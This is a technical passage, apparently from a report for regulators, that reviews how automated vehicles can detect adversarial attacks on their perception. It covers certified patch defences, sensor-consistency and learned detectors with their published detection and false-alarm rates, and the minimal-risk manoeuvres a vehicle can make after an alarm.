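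Two of the detectors used neural networks trained to recognise attacked images. On the handwritten digits, they caught about 98% of attacks by someone who didn't know about the detectors. Carlini and Wagner then treated the classifier and detector as a single network with one extra label, "attack", and searched for changes to the image that would make this network output a chosen wrong label. They succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than those needed to fool the classifier alone. Withholding the trained detector from the attacker didn't help much, since an attacker who trained a substitute on separate data still succeeded 98% of the time.

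On the colour photographs, the same two methods did badly even against an attacker who did not know about them. When they caught 70% of attacks, they also raised false alarms on 40% of clean images.

Another detector worked on digits because it relied on a peculiarity of the MNIST dataset rather than a general property of attacks. The pixels around the edge of an MNIST image are nearly always zero, and attack software tended to change them. An attacker who knew this could leave the edge alone. The colour photographs have no such blank border, and the statistical difference between clean and attacked images disappeared in them.

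One detector ran the network many times with random parts switched off and looked for inconsistent labels. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack failed, with the detector still catching 60% of attempts. They defeated it only after rewriting the function that the attack optimises. A tester who had stopped after the first attack would have reported that the detector worked fairly well. Of the ten detectors, five gave no extra protection against a fully informed attacker, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images.

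Tramèr's theorem can be used to check later claims of this kind quickly, by converting a detector's published result into the classifier it implies and comparing that with the best one known. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors, and 12 implied a classifier far better than any that existed. One detector for colour photographs had a claimed robust accuracy of 75%, which implied a classifier with the same robust accuracy at half the distance. The best real classifier achieved 30%. Another detector supposedly withstood changes to handwritten digits larger than the average distance between one digit and the nearest example of a different digit, so an attacker could have replaced the digit while staying within that limit.

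Most of the 14 detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, and some had been tested against adaptive attacks that were probably too weak. Tramèr notes that later evaluations with stronger attacks broke many of these detectors completely. Methods with mathematical guarantees avoid this problem, and their results fit the theorem closely. At one distance, a guaranteed detector reached 37% robust accuracy, compared with 39% for a guaranteed classifier at half that distance. When both distances were doubled, the figures were 32% and 33%.

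### Certified detection and certified recovery

Similar guarantees exist for patches. A method certifies an image if it provably withstands every patch up to a stated size, whatever the patch's pattern or position, even when the attacker fully knows the method. Certified detection guarantees an alarm whenever a patch produces a wrong label, while certified recovery guarantees the right label despite the patch. For a single image, the first corresponds to a detection requirement and the second to a correctness requirement. The share of test images that a method certifies measures how far it meets the corresponding requirement.

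#### How the methods work

*PatchGuard++* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) detects patches by masking a network's internal features. Each feature depends on only a small area of the image, so a patch can corrupt only a limited block of features. The method slides a mask large enough to cover the whole corrupted block across the features and records the predicted label at each position. It raises an alarm if a masked label differs from the unmasked one and the network's confidence in the masked label exceeds a threshold.

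The guarantee holds for any clean image that the network labels correctly, with confidence above the threshold, at every mask position. Wherever an attacker puts the patch, one mask position removes all its effects, and what remains is the same as for the clean image. The label at that position is therefore correct, whatever the patch contains. If the unmasked label is wrong, the two labels differ and the alarm goes off.

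Recovery is harder because a disagreement doesn't reveal which label is right. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, solve this with a second round of masks, placed directly on the image. In their standard version there are 36 masks, arranged so that at least one covers the patch completely wherever it is. The method then proceeds as follows:

1. Label the image under each of the 36 masks. If all the labels agree, output that label.
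2. If they disagree, take each mask that gave a minority label and add every mask in turn as a second one. If the label never changes, output it.
3. If no minority label survives, output the majority label.

PatchCleanser certifies a clean image if the network labels it correctly under every pair of masks. If an attacker adds a patch to such an image, the first-round mask that covers the patch still gives the right label, so the 36 first-round labels can't all agree on a wrong one. The right label also stays the same under any second mask. A wrong label can't pass the second round, because one of the second masks will cover the patch and restore the right label.

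Detecting one patch with masks therefore requires correct labels under each individual mask, and recovering from one patch requires them under every pair of masks. Detecting two patches also requires correct labels under every pair, so the same condition lets a defence detect two patches or correct one, as in the patch version of Tramèr's theorem. Masking makes this practical because blanking out a patch replaces the impossible search for what was underneath. Recovery still needs twice as many masks as detection when there are more patches. For two patches, a masking method needs two masks at a time for detection and four for recovery, as Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain in *MRCert*.

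Recovery also takes longer under attack. With 36 masks, a detector labels 36 masked images, while recovery may label as many as 666. In its most accurate setting, PatchCleanser took an average of 672 milliseconds per image, nearly all of the three quarters of a second available to the vehicle approaching the patched stop sign. A faster setting took 79 milliseconds but reduced the certified share from 62% to 44%. Using several processors in parallel would shorten both times.

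#### Certified rates and false alarms

Detection methods certify more images than recovery methods at the same patch size. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with a square patch covering 2% of the image, the detection method PatchGuard++ certified 39.0% of images, compared with 26.0% for PatchGuard, the recovery method it builds on. PatchCleanser raised the recovery rate to 62.1%, and Xiang and colleagues reached 74.3% for detection by using PatchCleanser's masks in an earlier method, Minority Reports.

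Much of this advantage comes from tolerating false alarms. At the same accuracy on clean images, about 84%, Minority Reports and PatchCleanser both certified about 60%. PatchGuard++ kept its lead over PatchGuard at similar clean accuracy, certifying 45.4% against 26.0%, but PatchGuard was a much weaker recovery method than PatchCleanser.

The trade-off is clearest in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which applied several alarm rules to the same network, again on ImageNet with a 2% patch. The first rule below is the paper's own method, HiCert, the second is simple agreement between masks, and the rest are versions of the PatchGuard++ rule.

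| The alarm goes off if | False alarms (share of correctly labelled clean images) | Certified images |
|---|---|---|
| Any mask changes the label or leaves confidence below 0.8 | 48.6% | 82.0% |
| Any mask changes the label | 16.0% | 69.3% |
| A mask changes the label with confidence above 0.5 | 5.6% | 61.4% |
| A mask changes the label with confidence above 0.7 | 1.5% | 51.5% |
| A mask changes the label with confidence above 0.8 | 0.7% | 42.4% |
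| A mask changes the label with confidence above 0.9 | 0.2% | 13.7% |

PatchCleanser lowered its network's clean accuracy by about one percentage point and certified 62.1%. With a similar loss from false alarms, the detector certifies somewhere between 42% and 52%. This comparison is rough because the networks differ. It suggests that a designer who can tolerate very few false alarms may do better to start with recovery than with one of these alarm rules. It can't show that detection is harder, because a recovery method already counts as a detector that never raises an alarm.

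The significance of HiCert's 82.0% also depends on how success is defined. Many of the images it certifies set off the alarm even without a patch. Only 42.4% of images are both certified and free of false alarms, against 69.3% for simple agreement between masks. If a false alarm counts as an error, as in Tramèr's definition, HiCert is the worse of the two. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) identifies the frequent use of fallback strategies as a general weakness of certified detection.

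Traffic signs are a harder test than their simple design suggests. Using agreement between masks, Zhou and colleagues certified detection for 74.3% of images of German road signs against a patch covering 2% of the image. The network read 97.5% of the clean images correctly, but this rule raises an alarm on every correctly read image that fails certification, so nearly a quarter of correctly read clean signs would cause a false alarm. When the researchers attacked the detector, they evaded it on between 7% and 19% of signs, depending on patch size. These attacks did not always reach the worst case that the certificate allows for.

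Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested recovery on the same collection of signs in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*. PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of images against a 2.4% patch. A mask big enough to cover the patch could also hide the digits in the middle of a sign, making speed limits of 30, 50 and 80 look the same. Training the networks on masked signs raised the certified share to between 53.5% and 60.0%.

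Masks that hide a sign's digits are a problem for detection too. In one normally trained network, a single mask over the centre caused errors on up to 59% of signs, so a detector based on agreement between masks could have certified at most 41%. That limit is still far above the 1.7% that recovery achieved with the same network. Detection had a large advantage when the network often misclassified masked signs, and better training probably removed much of that advantage.

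All these figures describe still images with one label each and patches added by computer, whereas a vehicle has to find several objects in moving video. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) addresses part of this difference by extending PatchCleanser to images with several labels. The certificates also apply to clean test images whose labels the tester already knows, so a vehicle can't use them to check whether its answer for the image in front of it is safe. MRCert can make that check while it runs, even for a patched image, but on ImageNet with a 2% patch it guarantees this for only 15.6% of images and all their patched versions.

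### When a detection requirement asks for less

Detecting an attack is clearly a weaker requirement than seeing correctly when the attack destroys information without replacing it with something plausible. A bright light that blinds a camera makes the sign impossible to read from the image, but the vehicle can easily detect that the image is useless. Tramèr's theorem doesn't cover this case because it uses a symmetric distance, which means that an attacker who can turn x into x̂ can also turn x̂ into x. Blinding isn't reversible in this way, since a light that can turn any scene white can't turn a white image into a chosen scene.

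When attackers can forge information, detecting an attack is easier than seeing correctly only within a certain range. If the threat model allows one patch, and signs with different meanings always differ in at least two patch-sized regions, detection is possible in principle, but correct reading may not be possible until they differ in three. Similarly, a vehicle with two equally trustworthy sensors, one of which may be under attack, can detect an attack in principle but may not be able to see correctly unless it knows which sensor to trust or has a third.

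The number of false alarms that the rule allows can matter more than either of these. Xiang and Mittal justify detection with the example of a car that alerts its driver and hands back control. An occasional needless alert may be tolerable there, so the designer can choose one of the more sensitive alarm rules. A driverless vehicle has nobody to hand control to, so each false alarm may end in a stop. The fewer of these stops a regulator will accept, the closer the two requirements become in difficulty.

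Detection is also much easier against attackers who don't know about the detector, as the 98% detection rates on handwritten digits showed. A rule that requires testing against only a fixed list of known attacks would therefore be easy to meet, but it would give little assurance against attackers who had studied the vehicle.

Regulators can unintentionally write a detection requirement that is nearly equivalent to requiring the vehicle to see correctly. If a rule covers adaptive attacks with two patches and allows hardly any false alarms, a detector that meets it contains the information needed to read the sign correctly when the attacker uses one patch. Detection is then easier for the manufacturer only because the vehicle doesn't have to extract that information before it reaches the junction.

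## How a vehicle can detect manipulated perception

Most attack detectors compare two pieces of evidence that should agree, such as the objects found by a camera and by a lidar, or an object's label and the way it moves. Others search the image for traces of manipulation, or flag anything that differs too much from ordinary driving. Several detectors caught more than 95% of attacks in published experiments. False alarms are the bigger obstacle, because the published rates are mostly far too high for a vehicle that stops at every alarm. Researchers also report these rates per object, per pair of frames or per sensor sample instead of per hour of driving.

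### Agreement between sensors

Many automated vehicles already carry cameras, lidar and radar, so a first check is to compare what they detect. Software converts each sensor's detections to a common coordinate system and matches those at the same position. If one sensor repeatedly detects an object that another should detect but doesn't, the software raises an alarm. This works when the attacker can manipulate only one type of sensor. For example, it can expose a projected image of a pedestrian, which has no body for the lidar to measure, or a false lidar object that is missing from the camera image.

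*Securing Platooning Vehicles* calls the principle "Shared Reality" and describes a version that ran on a custom hardware platform with little extra computation. A related thesis, *Securing Autonomous Vehicles with Robust Physical Invariants*, reports that comparing camera and lidar data helped identify slow attacks that SAVIOR, an earlier detector based on physical laws, could not detect.

Sensor fusion merges the sensors' data into one estimate without necessarily checking whether the sensors agree, so it doesn't automatically protect against a manipulated sensor. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD2*, attacked only the cameras of two simulated driving systems. The systems' driving scores fell by up to 99%, although their other sensors still worked normally.

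Sensor readings can also conflict when there is no attack. The detector in *PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) was only 86% accurate with lidar, because the lidar software sometimes missed objects that nobody had tampered with. A detector can wait to see whether a conflict persists, but waiting for five sweeps of a lidar that scans ten times a second takes half a second, and the vehicle approaching the patched stop sign had three quarters of a second in total.

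Comparing sensors can't expose the patched stop sign, because lidar can't read signs and a second camera would see the same patch. Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026) argue more generally in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* that spare sensors help against random failures but not against an attack designed for that type of sensor.

An attacker can also manipulate two types of sensor at once. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) proposes using an infrared laser to create a false object in the camera and spoofed pulses to create a matching one in the lidar. In 400 simulated attacks, 85.5% deceived PointPillars, a network that finds objects in lidar data. Since PointPillars doesn't use camera images, that figure measures only the lidar half of the attack. The claim that the two false objects would pass a fusion check rests on analysis. The simulation also left out sensor noise and the difficulty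 of synchronising the equipment. The weakness is plausible, but 85.5% is not a reliable estimate of the attack's success rate on a road.

### Consistency over time and with physics

A vehicle can detect some forged objects by checking whether its sensor data is physically possible. A real car blocks the laser pulses that hit it, so the lidar measures nothing in the shadow behind it. If the lidar registers a car and also measures the road directly behind it, the car is probably forged. This check can work on a single lidar sweep, but it is less useful when there is nothing behind the forged car to measure.

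A vehicle can also check for manipulation by comparing successive lidar sweeps. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) predicts where each object should be and compares that with where the lidar software finds it. In the experiment, a fake object appeared about 8 metres ahead in each of 362 frames. The method detected over 98% of fake vehicles, with a recall of 91%, but did much worse on fake pedestrians and cyclists. *ADoPT*, by Cho, Cao and colleagues, tracks individual lidar points instead of whole objects and looks for clusters with no counterpart in earlier frames.

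Both methods suit ghosts that appear suddenly. A ghost that starts far away and approaches smoothly would have a more convincing history. Real objects can also appear suddenly, as when a child steps out from behind a van, so a vehicle should never use this check to dismiss an object and drive on.

#### Comparing an object's label with its movement

An attacker may leave an object visible but change its label. If a car ahead registers as a person, for example, the vehicle behind may brake hard on a motorway. Man, Muller and colleagues (2023), in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, built a detector called PercepGuard for such attacks:

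1. The vehicle's ordinary software draws a box around each object and follows it from frame to frame, producing a track.
2. A second network receives the position, height and width of the box in each frame, but not the image.
3. From this sequence, the second network predicts what kind of object it is.
4. If the prediction differs from the label after about five frames, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

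PercepGuard raised false alarms on 5% of tracks in real driving footage. It caught over 99% of attacks by people who didn't know about it. Attackers who adapted to it reduced the detection rate to 86% with a patch of 60 by 60 pixels in an image 416 pixels square, and to 42% when they could alter everything in view except the sky.

Adding speed data improves detection, because an object that keeps pace with a car at 40 mph can't be a person on foot. In simulation, Man and colleagues gave the second network the vehicle's own speed and the object's relative speed, and it caught 99% of adaptive patch attacks. The rate fell to 85% when the attacker also falsified the vehicle's speed sensor, and to 73% when they falsified the lidar as well. These attacks are difficult because falsifying the speed sensor requires getting within a few centimetres of the vehicle.

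Man and colleagues report a delay of 0.17 seconds, which is how long five frames take at 30 frames a second. But their footage had only five frames a second, so the five frames covered most of a second of movement. Five frames from a faster camera would show much less movement and might not be enough. Some attacks also need fewer than five frames. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019) describes one that misdirects the tracker itself and succeeded nearly every time after altering three consecutive frames.

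On real roads and in a car park, PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks that used a monitor or a projector on a moving vehicle. The two it missed were pictures of people on a vehicle moving at 2 mph, a normal walking speed. With so few attempts, the true detection rate could be from about 85% to 99%. Yu and colleagues later ran PercepGuard on their own data and found a similar detection rate, 96%, but a false alarm rate of 23%. PercepGuard often mistook pedestrians and cyclists for vehicles.

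#### Adding size, texture and behaviour

PhySense, the detector that Yu and colleagues designed, uses an object's three-dimensional size, surface texture, behaviour and interactions with nearby objects to check its label. It represents the objects in a scene as a connected graph and infers their most probable labels jointly. If these differ from the vehicle's own labels, it reports an attack. Size mattered most, as the share of wrong labels that PhySense could correct fell from 98% to 70% without it. This makes sense because a printed patch can't easily change a car's physical size.

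PhySense detected over 99% of successful attacks on three datasets and took 37 milliseconds on average. It raised false alarms on about 5% of objects in two of the datasets and on none in the third. Many of its errors came from confusing cars with trucks, which would rarely affect how a vehicle drives. The results also include a false negative rate of over 5% on one dataset, which is hard to reconcile with 99% detection, so a regulator would want the raw counts.

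Yu and colleagues also drove a Tesla Model 3 for 8.6 hours, some of that time behind vehicles carrying printed, displayed and projected patterns. They ran their own perception software on recordings from the car's cameras, so the results don't apply to Tesla's system, and no alarm caused the car to brake. Displayed and projected patterns often failed in daylight, so the team tested those in the dark or indoors.

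Yu and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks on PhySense. Two produced patterns that evaded it at least once in 12% and 7% of cases, and the third never worked. These results are encouraging, but the attacks relied on a slow trial-and-error search because parts of PhySense don't allow the usual optimisation, and Yu and colleagues accept that more time and computing would improve them. One detector that Carlini and Wagner tested also withstood their first adaptive attack but failed against a better one. *FlyTrap* (2025) describes an umbrella pattern, optimised to look consistent across space and time, that got past several kinds of consistency check in systems that follow a target by camera.

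*VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues) checks the tracker as well as the label, using separate software to reconstruct an object's parts and match them to the tracker's output. But all these methods need an object to examine, so if a patch hides a stop sign completely, there is no track to check. They can also miss a stop sign misread as another sign, because it moves through the image exactly as it should.

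### Consistency with the map and the scene

If the map shows a stop sign at the junction and the camera finds none, the vehicle can raise an alarm as soon as the sign should have become visible. This check needs almost no computing, but it can't look for a temporary sign that isn't on the map, and it raises a false alarm if workers have removed a sign that is still on the map. It also depends on knowing the vehicle's position, so an attacker who forges satellite signals could make the vehicle compare the scene with the wrong junction.

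A vehicle can run a similar test without a map by using general knowledge about signs. Man and colleagues describe earlier work that checks whether a sign's colour, text and shape fit together. A stop sign must be an octagon, so an octagonal plate that the network classifies as a speed limit sign should raise an alarm. A patch that changes the classification usually doesn't change the sign's outline. The test fails if the attack stops the vehicle from detecting any sign, unless separate software looks for the shape.

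A vehicle can also check whether an object fits its surroundings. A detector called SCEME learns which objects, backgrounds and scenes usually occur together, and flags an object that doesn't fit. Its accuracy varies with the number of objects in view. It also processes one frame at a time, so it can't distinguish a person crossing in front of a waiting car from a car ahead mislabelled as a person. Man and colleagues fed SCEME's description of the scene over five frames into PercepGuard's second network. The combination detected 98% of 200 attacked sequences, with false alarms on 3% of clean ones.

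#### Projected phantoms

A projected phantom gives off light, has no thickness, and takes on the texture of the surface behind it. A detector can check for each of these properties and whether the object's surroundings make sense. Surroundings seem to affect even ordinary perception software. When Man and colleagues showed pictures of stop signs on the back of a moving vehicle, the object detector accepted 40% of those on a monitor and 20% of those from a projector, perhaps because the signs had no poles. It accepted about 60% of the pictures of people.

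PercepGuard caught every phantom stop sign that fooled the object detector, because the phantoms moved along the road and real stop signs don't. A phantom sign on a wall is harder to catch, since it stays still like a real one. Measuring depth would reveal that a phantom pedestrian on a wall is flat, but real signs are flat too, so detecting a phantom sign requires checking its lighting, its texture or the map.

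Some phantoms occur without an attacker. For example, a life-size photograph of a person on the side of a bus could fool the same perception software and set off the same alarm.

### Learned detectors on images and network activations

A network trained to spot manipulated images needs neither a map nor a second type of sensor. Its weakness is that it may learn the marks of particular attacks. Carlini and Wagner's adaptive attacks, which defeated ten older detectors, are one illustration, and later tests on driving data provide others:

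- NIC looks for unusual activity inside the perception network. Man and colleagues found that it couldn't detect ordinary pictures of people and signs, because these produce the same activity as real ones. The comparison was a little unfair, as NIC was designed to label single images and they had to adapt it.
- Jujutsu cuts out the most influential part of an image and pastes it into others. If the label follows, the cut-out is probably a patch. Yu and colleagues found that it missed 80% of attacks, because patches in realistic driving scenes don't produce the same wrong label everywhere.

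Certified patch detection avoids this dependence on known patterns but covers only patches up to a stated size.

Kaur and Kantaros (2023), in *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data*, combine an image detector with a majority vote over video frames and test the method on traffic signs. Suppose a detector flags 70% of attacked frames and 10% of clean ones. If frames are independent, a majority vote over five frames raises detection to 84% and cuts false alarms to under 1%. But if the detector flags only 40% of attacked frames, voting reduces detection to 32%. Frames showing the same adversarial patch are far from independent, so the real benefit would be smaller.

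A vehicle could check its perception with a second model of a different kind. In *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) adapted vision-language models, which are trained on images and text together, to read signs, find lanes and detect vehicles. Attacks reduced the accuracy of conventional networks by 33% to 74%, but that of the adapted models by less than 8% on average. If a vehicle ran both side by side, a disagreement could raise an alarm, so an adaptive attacker would have to fool both in the same way.

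#### AD²

AD² (Sahu et al., February 2026) is the clearest recent example of a learned detector with near-perfect results backed by limited evidence. One experiment in the paper tests how attacks affect a driving vehicle, and a separate one tests whether a network can detect them.

For the driving experiment, Sahu and colleagues used CARLA, a driving simulator, in a closed loop, which means that each steering or braking decision changes what the cameras see next. The two driving systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, are both end-to-end AI models, and each drove a 1,130-metre route in dense traffic. The attackers could not query the systems or inspect their networks, and they used three attacks on the cameras:

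- Blur, imitating sound waves that disturb a camera's image stabiliser.
- Coloured strips across the image, imitating electromagnetic interference.
- Small digital changes that make ghost objects appear. Unlike the other two, this attack altered the image data directly.

The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each collision or traffic violation. Hitting a pedestrian, for example, halves the score. The table gives some of the scores, with the ghost-object attack at its weaker setting and the interference at its most severe.

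| Attack | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74 |
| Blur in every frame | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Blur in every 11th frame | 36 | 70 |
| Ghost objects in every frame | 23 | 70 |
| Ghost objects in every 11th frame | 60 | 42 |
| Interference in every frame | 0.3 | 60 |
| Interference in every 11th frame | 22 | 100 |

Under continuous blur, Transfuser had 11 collisions and ran three red lights. Attacking every 11th frame, or about twice a second, was often enough to cause a collision or a red-light violation, so a detector can't safely ignore isolated bad frames. The scores come from a single route in a simulator with some randomness, so they can't reliably rank the attacks. Interfuser, for example, did better under some attacks than under none, because without an attack it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time.

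The AD² detector receives images from three overlapping cameras at two successive moments. It compresses each image to 64 numbers, compares the three views with each other, and then compares the current moment with the previous one. It outputs one of four labels: clean, blur, ghost objects or interference. It takes 0.16 milliseconds on a workstation graphics card and needs only one earlier frame, so in principle it could raise an alarm almost immediately.

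Sahu and colleagues trained the detector on 11,210 pairs of moments from one route and tested it on 4,450 from another. It labelled every test pair correctly. CyberDet, a detector with about 20 times as many parameters, scored 98%.

These results don't yet support a detection rate for vehicles. The test used the same three attacks as the training, and none was a patch or a projection. Only 1,780 of the test pairs were clean, so the true rate could be one false alarm in 600 pairs. The simulated cameras produced 20 pairs a second, so that would mean a false alarm every 30 seconds on average. The detector only labelled recorded images after the drives, so nobody knows how many of the collisions a timely alarm would have prevented.

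Sahu and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector. They argue that an adaptive attack would require very precise sound or electromagnetic patterns, which background noise would disturb. This argument is reasonable for blur and interference, but it doesn't apply to the ghost objects, which the attacker adds digitally. They leave adaptive attacks for future work, as well as how the vehicle should respond to an alarm. For the response, they suggest a backup safe-mode controller with precomputed actions such as parking safely.

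### General anomaly and out-of-distribution monitors

An out-of-distribution monitor learns what normal data looks like and raises an alarm when new data differs too much from it. It needs no examples of attacks, so it might catch one that nobody has thought of. But it measures only how unusual the input is, so it can also raise an alarm for snow, a fallen tree or a carnival float, and it may miss a carefully designed adversarial patch.

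Sahu and colleagues tested two versions of this approach on their simulated images. Both identified blur perfectly. However, images with ghost objects or interference overlapped too much with clean images for the monitors to separate them, and both monitors labelled over 99% of clean images as interference.

Monitors can also use data on the vehicle's behaviour. Tsai and colleagues blinded the depth camera of a small self-driving test car with a laser and trained seven standard classifiers on the car's data. The best classifier detected 89% of the samples recorded during an attack, and 80% of its alarms were correct. With roughly equal numbers of normal and attacked samples, this implies a false-alarm rate of about 22% on normal samples.

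In a separate test, Tsai and colleagues adjusted the alarm threshold and reported that the system missed no attacks and raised false alarms on 4% of normal samples. They seem to have chosen the threshold using the same data they tested it on, which tends to make results look better. The classifiers had also been trained on labelled examples of the laser attack, so the experiment doesn't show that they would detect an unfamiliar one. The proposed architecture responds to an alarm by switching to a fallback module instead of stopping the vehicle, which makes frequent false alarms less disruptive.

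### Comparing the detectors

| Method | What it catches | What it misses | Could its published figures support a requirement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between sensors | False or missing objects in one type of sensor | Altered signs, and coordinated attacks on several sensors | No. The 85.5% in *Cross-Modal Phantom* is a simulated attack success rate, not a detection rate |
| Time and physics | Sudden lidar ghosts, and objects whose label doesn't fit their size or movement | Hidden signs, misread signs, and some phantoms at walking speed | Partly. Researchers used road footage and adaptive attacks, but false alarms on 5% of objects are too frequent |
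| Map and scene | Missing mapped signs, and objects in implausible places | Temporary signs, and attacks that also falsify the vehicle's position | Not yet. The 98% detection rate comes from 200 sequences |
| Learned detectors | Attacks similar to those in the training data | Unfamiliar attacks, and many adaptive ones | Only for a fixed list of known attacks |
| Anomaly monitors | Blinding, strong blur and other obvious disturbances | Subtle attacks that resemble normal data | No. False alarm rates range from 4% of samples to nearly all of them |

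Combining methods would cover more attacks, and a map check with a label-and-movement check is a sensible pair for signs and vehicles. But if each method can raise an alarm on its own, their false alarms add up. Requiring two methods to agree would reduce false alarms but miss attacks that only one can detect.

### Recognising an attack or recognising unreliable perception

A rule could require the vehicle to recognise that someone is attacking it, or only that its perception has become unreliable. The immediate danger is the same whether a patch or low sun has hidden a stop sign, and the vehicle needs to respond in time either way. The vehicle also can't observe anyone's intentions: a sticker may be an attack or a prank, and a photograph on a bus may be an advertisement.

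Requiring vehicles to recognise every attack would create hazards, because alarms would make cars stop unnecessarily. Most of the patches that Wang, Xie and colleagues tried on commercial cars had no effect, and a car that reads a patched sign correctly does not need to stop. The trigger for an alarm should therefore be a perception error that could affect driving, or strong evidence of one.

This choice changes how testers count false alarms. If a vehicle raises an alarm because fog has hidden a pedestrian, the alarm is false in the sense used so far, because nobody is manipulating the vehicle's perception. Under a rule about unreliable perception, the same alarm is justified. Testers would have to record these alarms separately, and count an alarm as unnecessary only if the vehicle could perceive well enough to continue safely. They can judge this on a test track, where they know what is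 there, but it is harder on public roads.

A rule about unreliable perception must still include attacks in its tests. Otherwise, a manufacturer could build a monitor that handles fog, glare and dirt very well and present it as protection against attackers. Unlike bad weather, an attacker can adapt to the monitor and search for errors it misses.

The vehicle shouldn't have to diagnose the cause before it responds safely, but knowing the cause becomes more useful afterwards. A dirty lens needs cleaning, while a laser aimed at the lens may require moving away and telling the police. A label such as AD²'s "interference" could also help the vehicle decide which sensors to stop relying on. A rule could require the vehicle to save the sensor data and record which check failed, so that investigators can work out the cause later.

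## Choosing the manoeuvre after an alarm

An alarm means that the vehicle's perception can't be fully trusted, but every manoeuvre that might make the vehicle safer also depends on perception. Stopping in the lane requires locating the lane, and pulling over also requires detecting what is beside and behind the vehicle. The attack may continue throughout the manoeuvre, so an attacker who has shifted the vehicle's estimated position can keep steering it off the road while it brakes.

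The right manoeuvre depends on which information the vehicle can still use. If someone has put a patch on a stop sign, the vehicle can still detect lane markings and traffic, so almost any manoeuvre is possible. Forged satellite signals can mislead the vehicle about its position on the map while it still detects other cars. A ghost vehicle in the lidar data can make an empty shoulder look occupied when the vehicle needs somewhere to stop.

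### Six possible responses

ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (ISO 23793-1, 2024) sets requirements for the two simplest minimal-risk manoeuvres. In a straight stop (type 1), the vehicle brakes without steering. In an in-lane stop (type 2), it also steers to stay in its lane. In 2024 ISO began work on a second part about type 3, a stop on the road shoulder. An early ISO proposal had five types, including stops in an adjacent lane and in a parking lane.

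The ISO standard doesn't cover how a vehicle detects a problem or decides to start a minimal-risk manoeuvre, because the industry has not agreed on how to classify the many possible causes. A detection requirement therefore has to specify which alarms lead to which manoeuvre. ISO describes the minimal-risk manoeuvre as a last countermeasure for a vehicle that can't continue driving, which allows milder responses first.

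| Response | What the vehicle must still sense | Time under attack | When it is the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore one sensor and drive on | Everything that sensor provided, from another source | Until it is out of the attacker's range | It can't tell which sensor is wrong, or no other sensor can do the job |
| Slow down | The lane and any obstacles | Longer than at full speed, if the attacker stays in one place | The attacker can keep up with it, or traffic behind is much faster |
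| Hand over to a person in the vehicle | The lane and any obstacles, until the person takes over | Several seconds or more | The danger is closer than that, or nobody on board can drive |
| Ask for remote assistance | The lane and any obstacles, until the answer arrives | Seconds to minutes | The vehicle is moving fast, the connection is poor, or the operator sees only manipulated data |
| Stop in lane (types 1 and 2) | Obstacles ahead and, for type 2, the lane | 3.5 seconds from 50 km/h, 9 seconds from 130 km/h | It would stop on a railway crossing or in fast traffic; type 1 also fails on bends |
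| Leave the lane and stop (type 3) | Its position, the road edge, free space, and traffic beside and behind | Often tens of seconds | The attack affects its position or its view to the side |

Ignoring a sensor disturbs traffic least, but the vehicle has to know which sensor is wrong, and a disagreement between two sources doesn't show which one is. Ignoring one also leaves the vehicle with less to check its perception against if a second sensor fails. The white paper *Safety First for Automated Driving* (Wood, Robbel et al., 2019) lists a separate capability for recognising when degraded operation is no longer available. A vehicle that ignores a sensor needs that capability because it may have to stop later.

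Slowing down shortens a vehicle's stopping distance but exposes it to an attacker for longer. A vehicle takes about 7 seconds to pass through a 100-metre stretch within an attacker's range at 50 km/h, and 18 seconds at 20 km/h. At the same braking rate, the lower speed cuts its stopping distance from 24 metres to 4. Slowing down is therefore a good choice when the vehicle may have missed an obstacle, but a poor one when the attack gets worse with time.

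A vehicle that asks a person to take over still needs another response to the alarm. If the person needs 10 seconds, a vehicle at 130 km/h travels 361 metres in the meantime and has to steer itself all the way. A remote operator also sees the road only through the vehicle's own sensors. The operator would probably recognise a stop sign with a patch on it in the camera image, but might be fooled by the same forged position or ghost vehicle as the software. Centres that analyse attacks for a whole fleet are slower still. Hamad, Finkenzeller and colleagues (2024), in *REACT*, cite a warning from the EU's cybersecurity agency that responding to a serious attack could take days or even weeks.

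Pulling over avoids leaving the vehicle in a traffic lane, but it relies on perception more than any other manoeuvre. A vehicle that drives another 500 metres at 80 km/h to reach a lay-by spends more than 20 seconds under possible attack, compared with less than 6 if it brakes to a stop in its lane. The longer drive is worthwhile after a misread speed-limit sign, which doesn't affect the vehicle's ability to find the lay-by. It is much riskier if the attack affects the vehicle's estimate of its position.

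### How far a stopping vehicle travels

A vehicle that brakes at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* takes *v*/*a* seconds to stop and covers *v*²/(2*a*) metres. The table uses 4 m/s², the highest deceleration a vehicle should aim for in a minimal-risk manoeuvre under EU rules.

| Speed | Time to stop | Distance to stop | Extra distance per half-second of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 2.1 s | 9 m | 4 m |
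| 50 km/h | 3.5 s | 24 m | 7 m |
| 80 km/h | 5.6 s | 62 m | 11 m |
| 130 km/h | 9.0 s | 163 m | 18 m |

The vehicle in the patched stop sign example stopped from 30 mph in about 15 metres, which requires braking at 6 m/s². At 4 m/s² it needs 22.5 metres. One of the detectors usually did not detect the clean sign until it was about 25 metres away, so a vehicle using it has 2.5 metres, or a fifth of a second, to raise an alarm and still stop gently at the line. A regulator has to allow harder braking, require earlier detection, or accept that the vehicle will cross the line.

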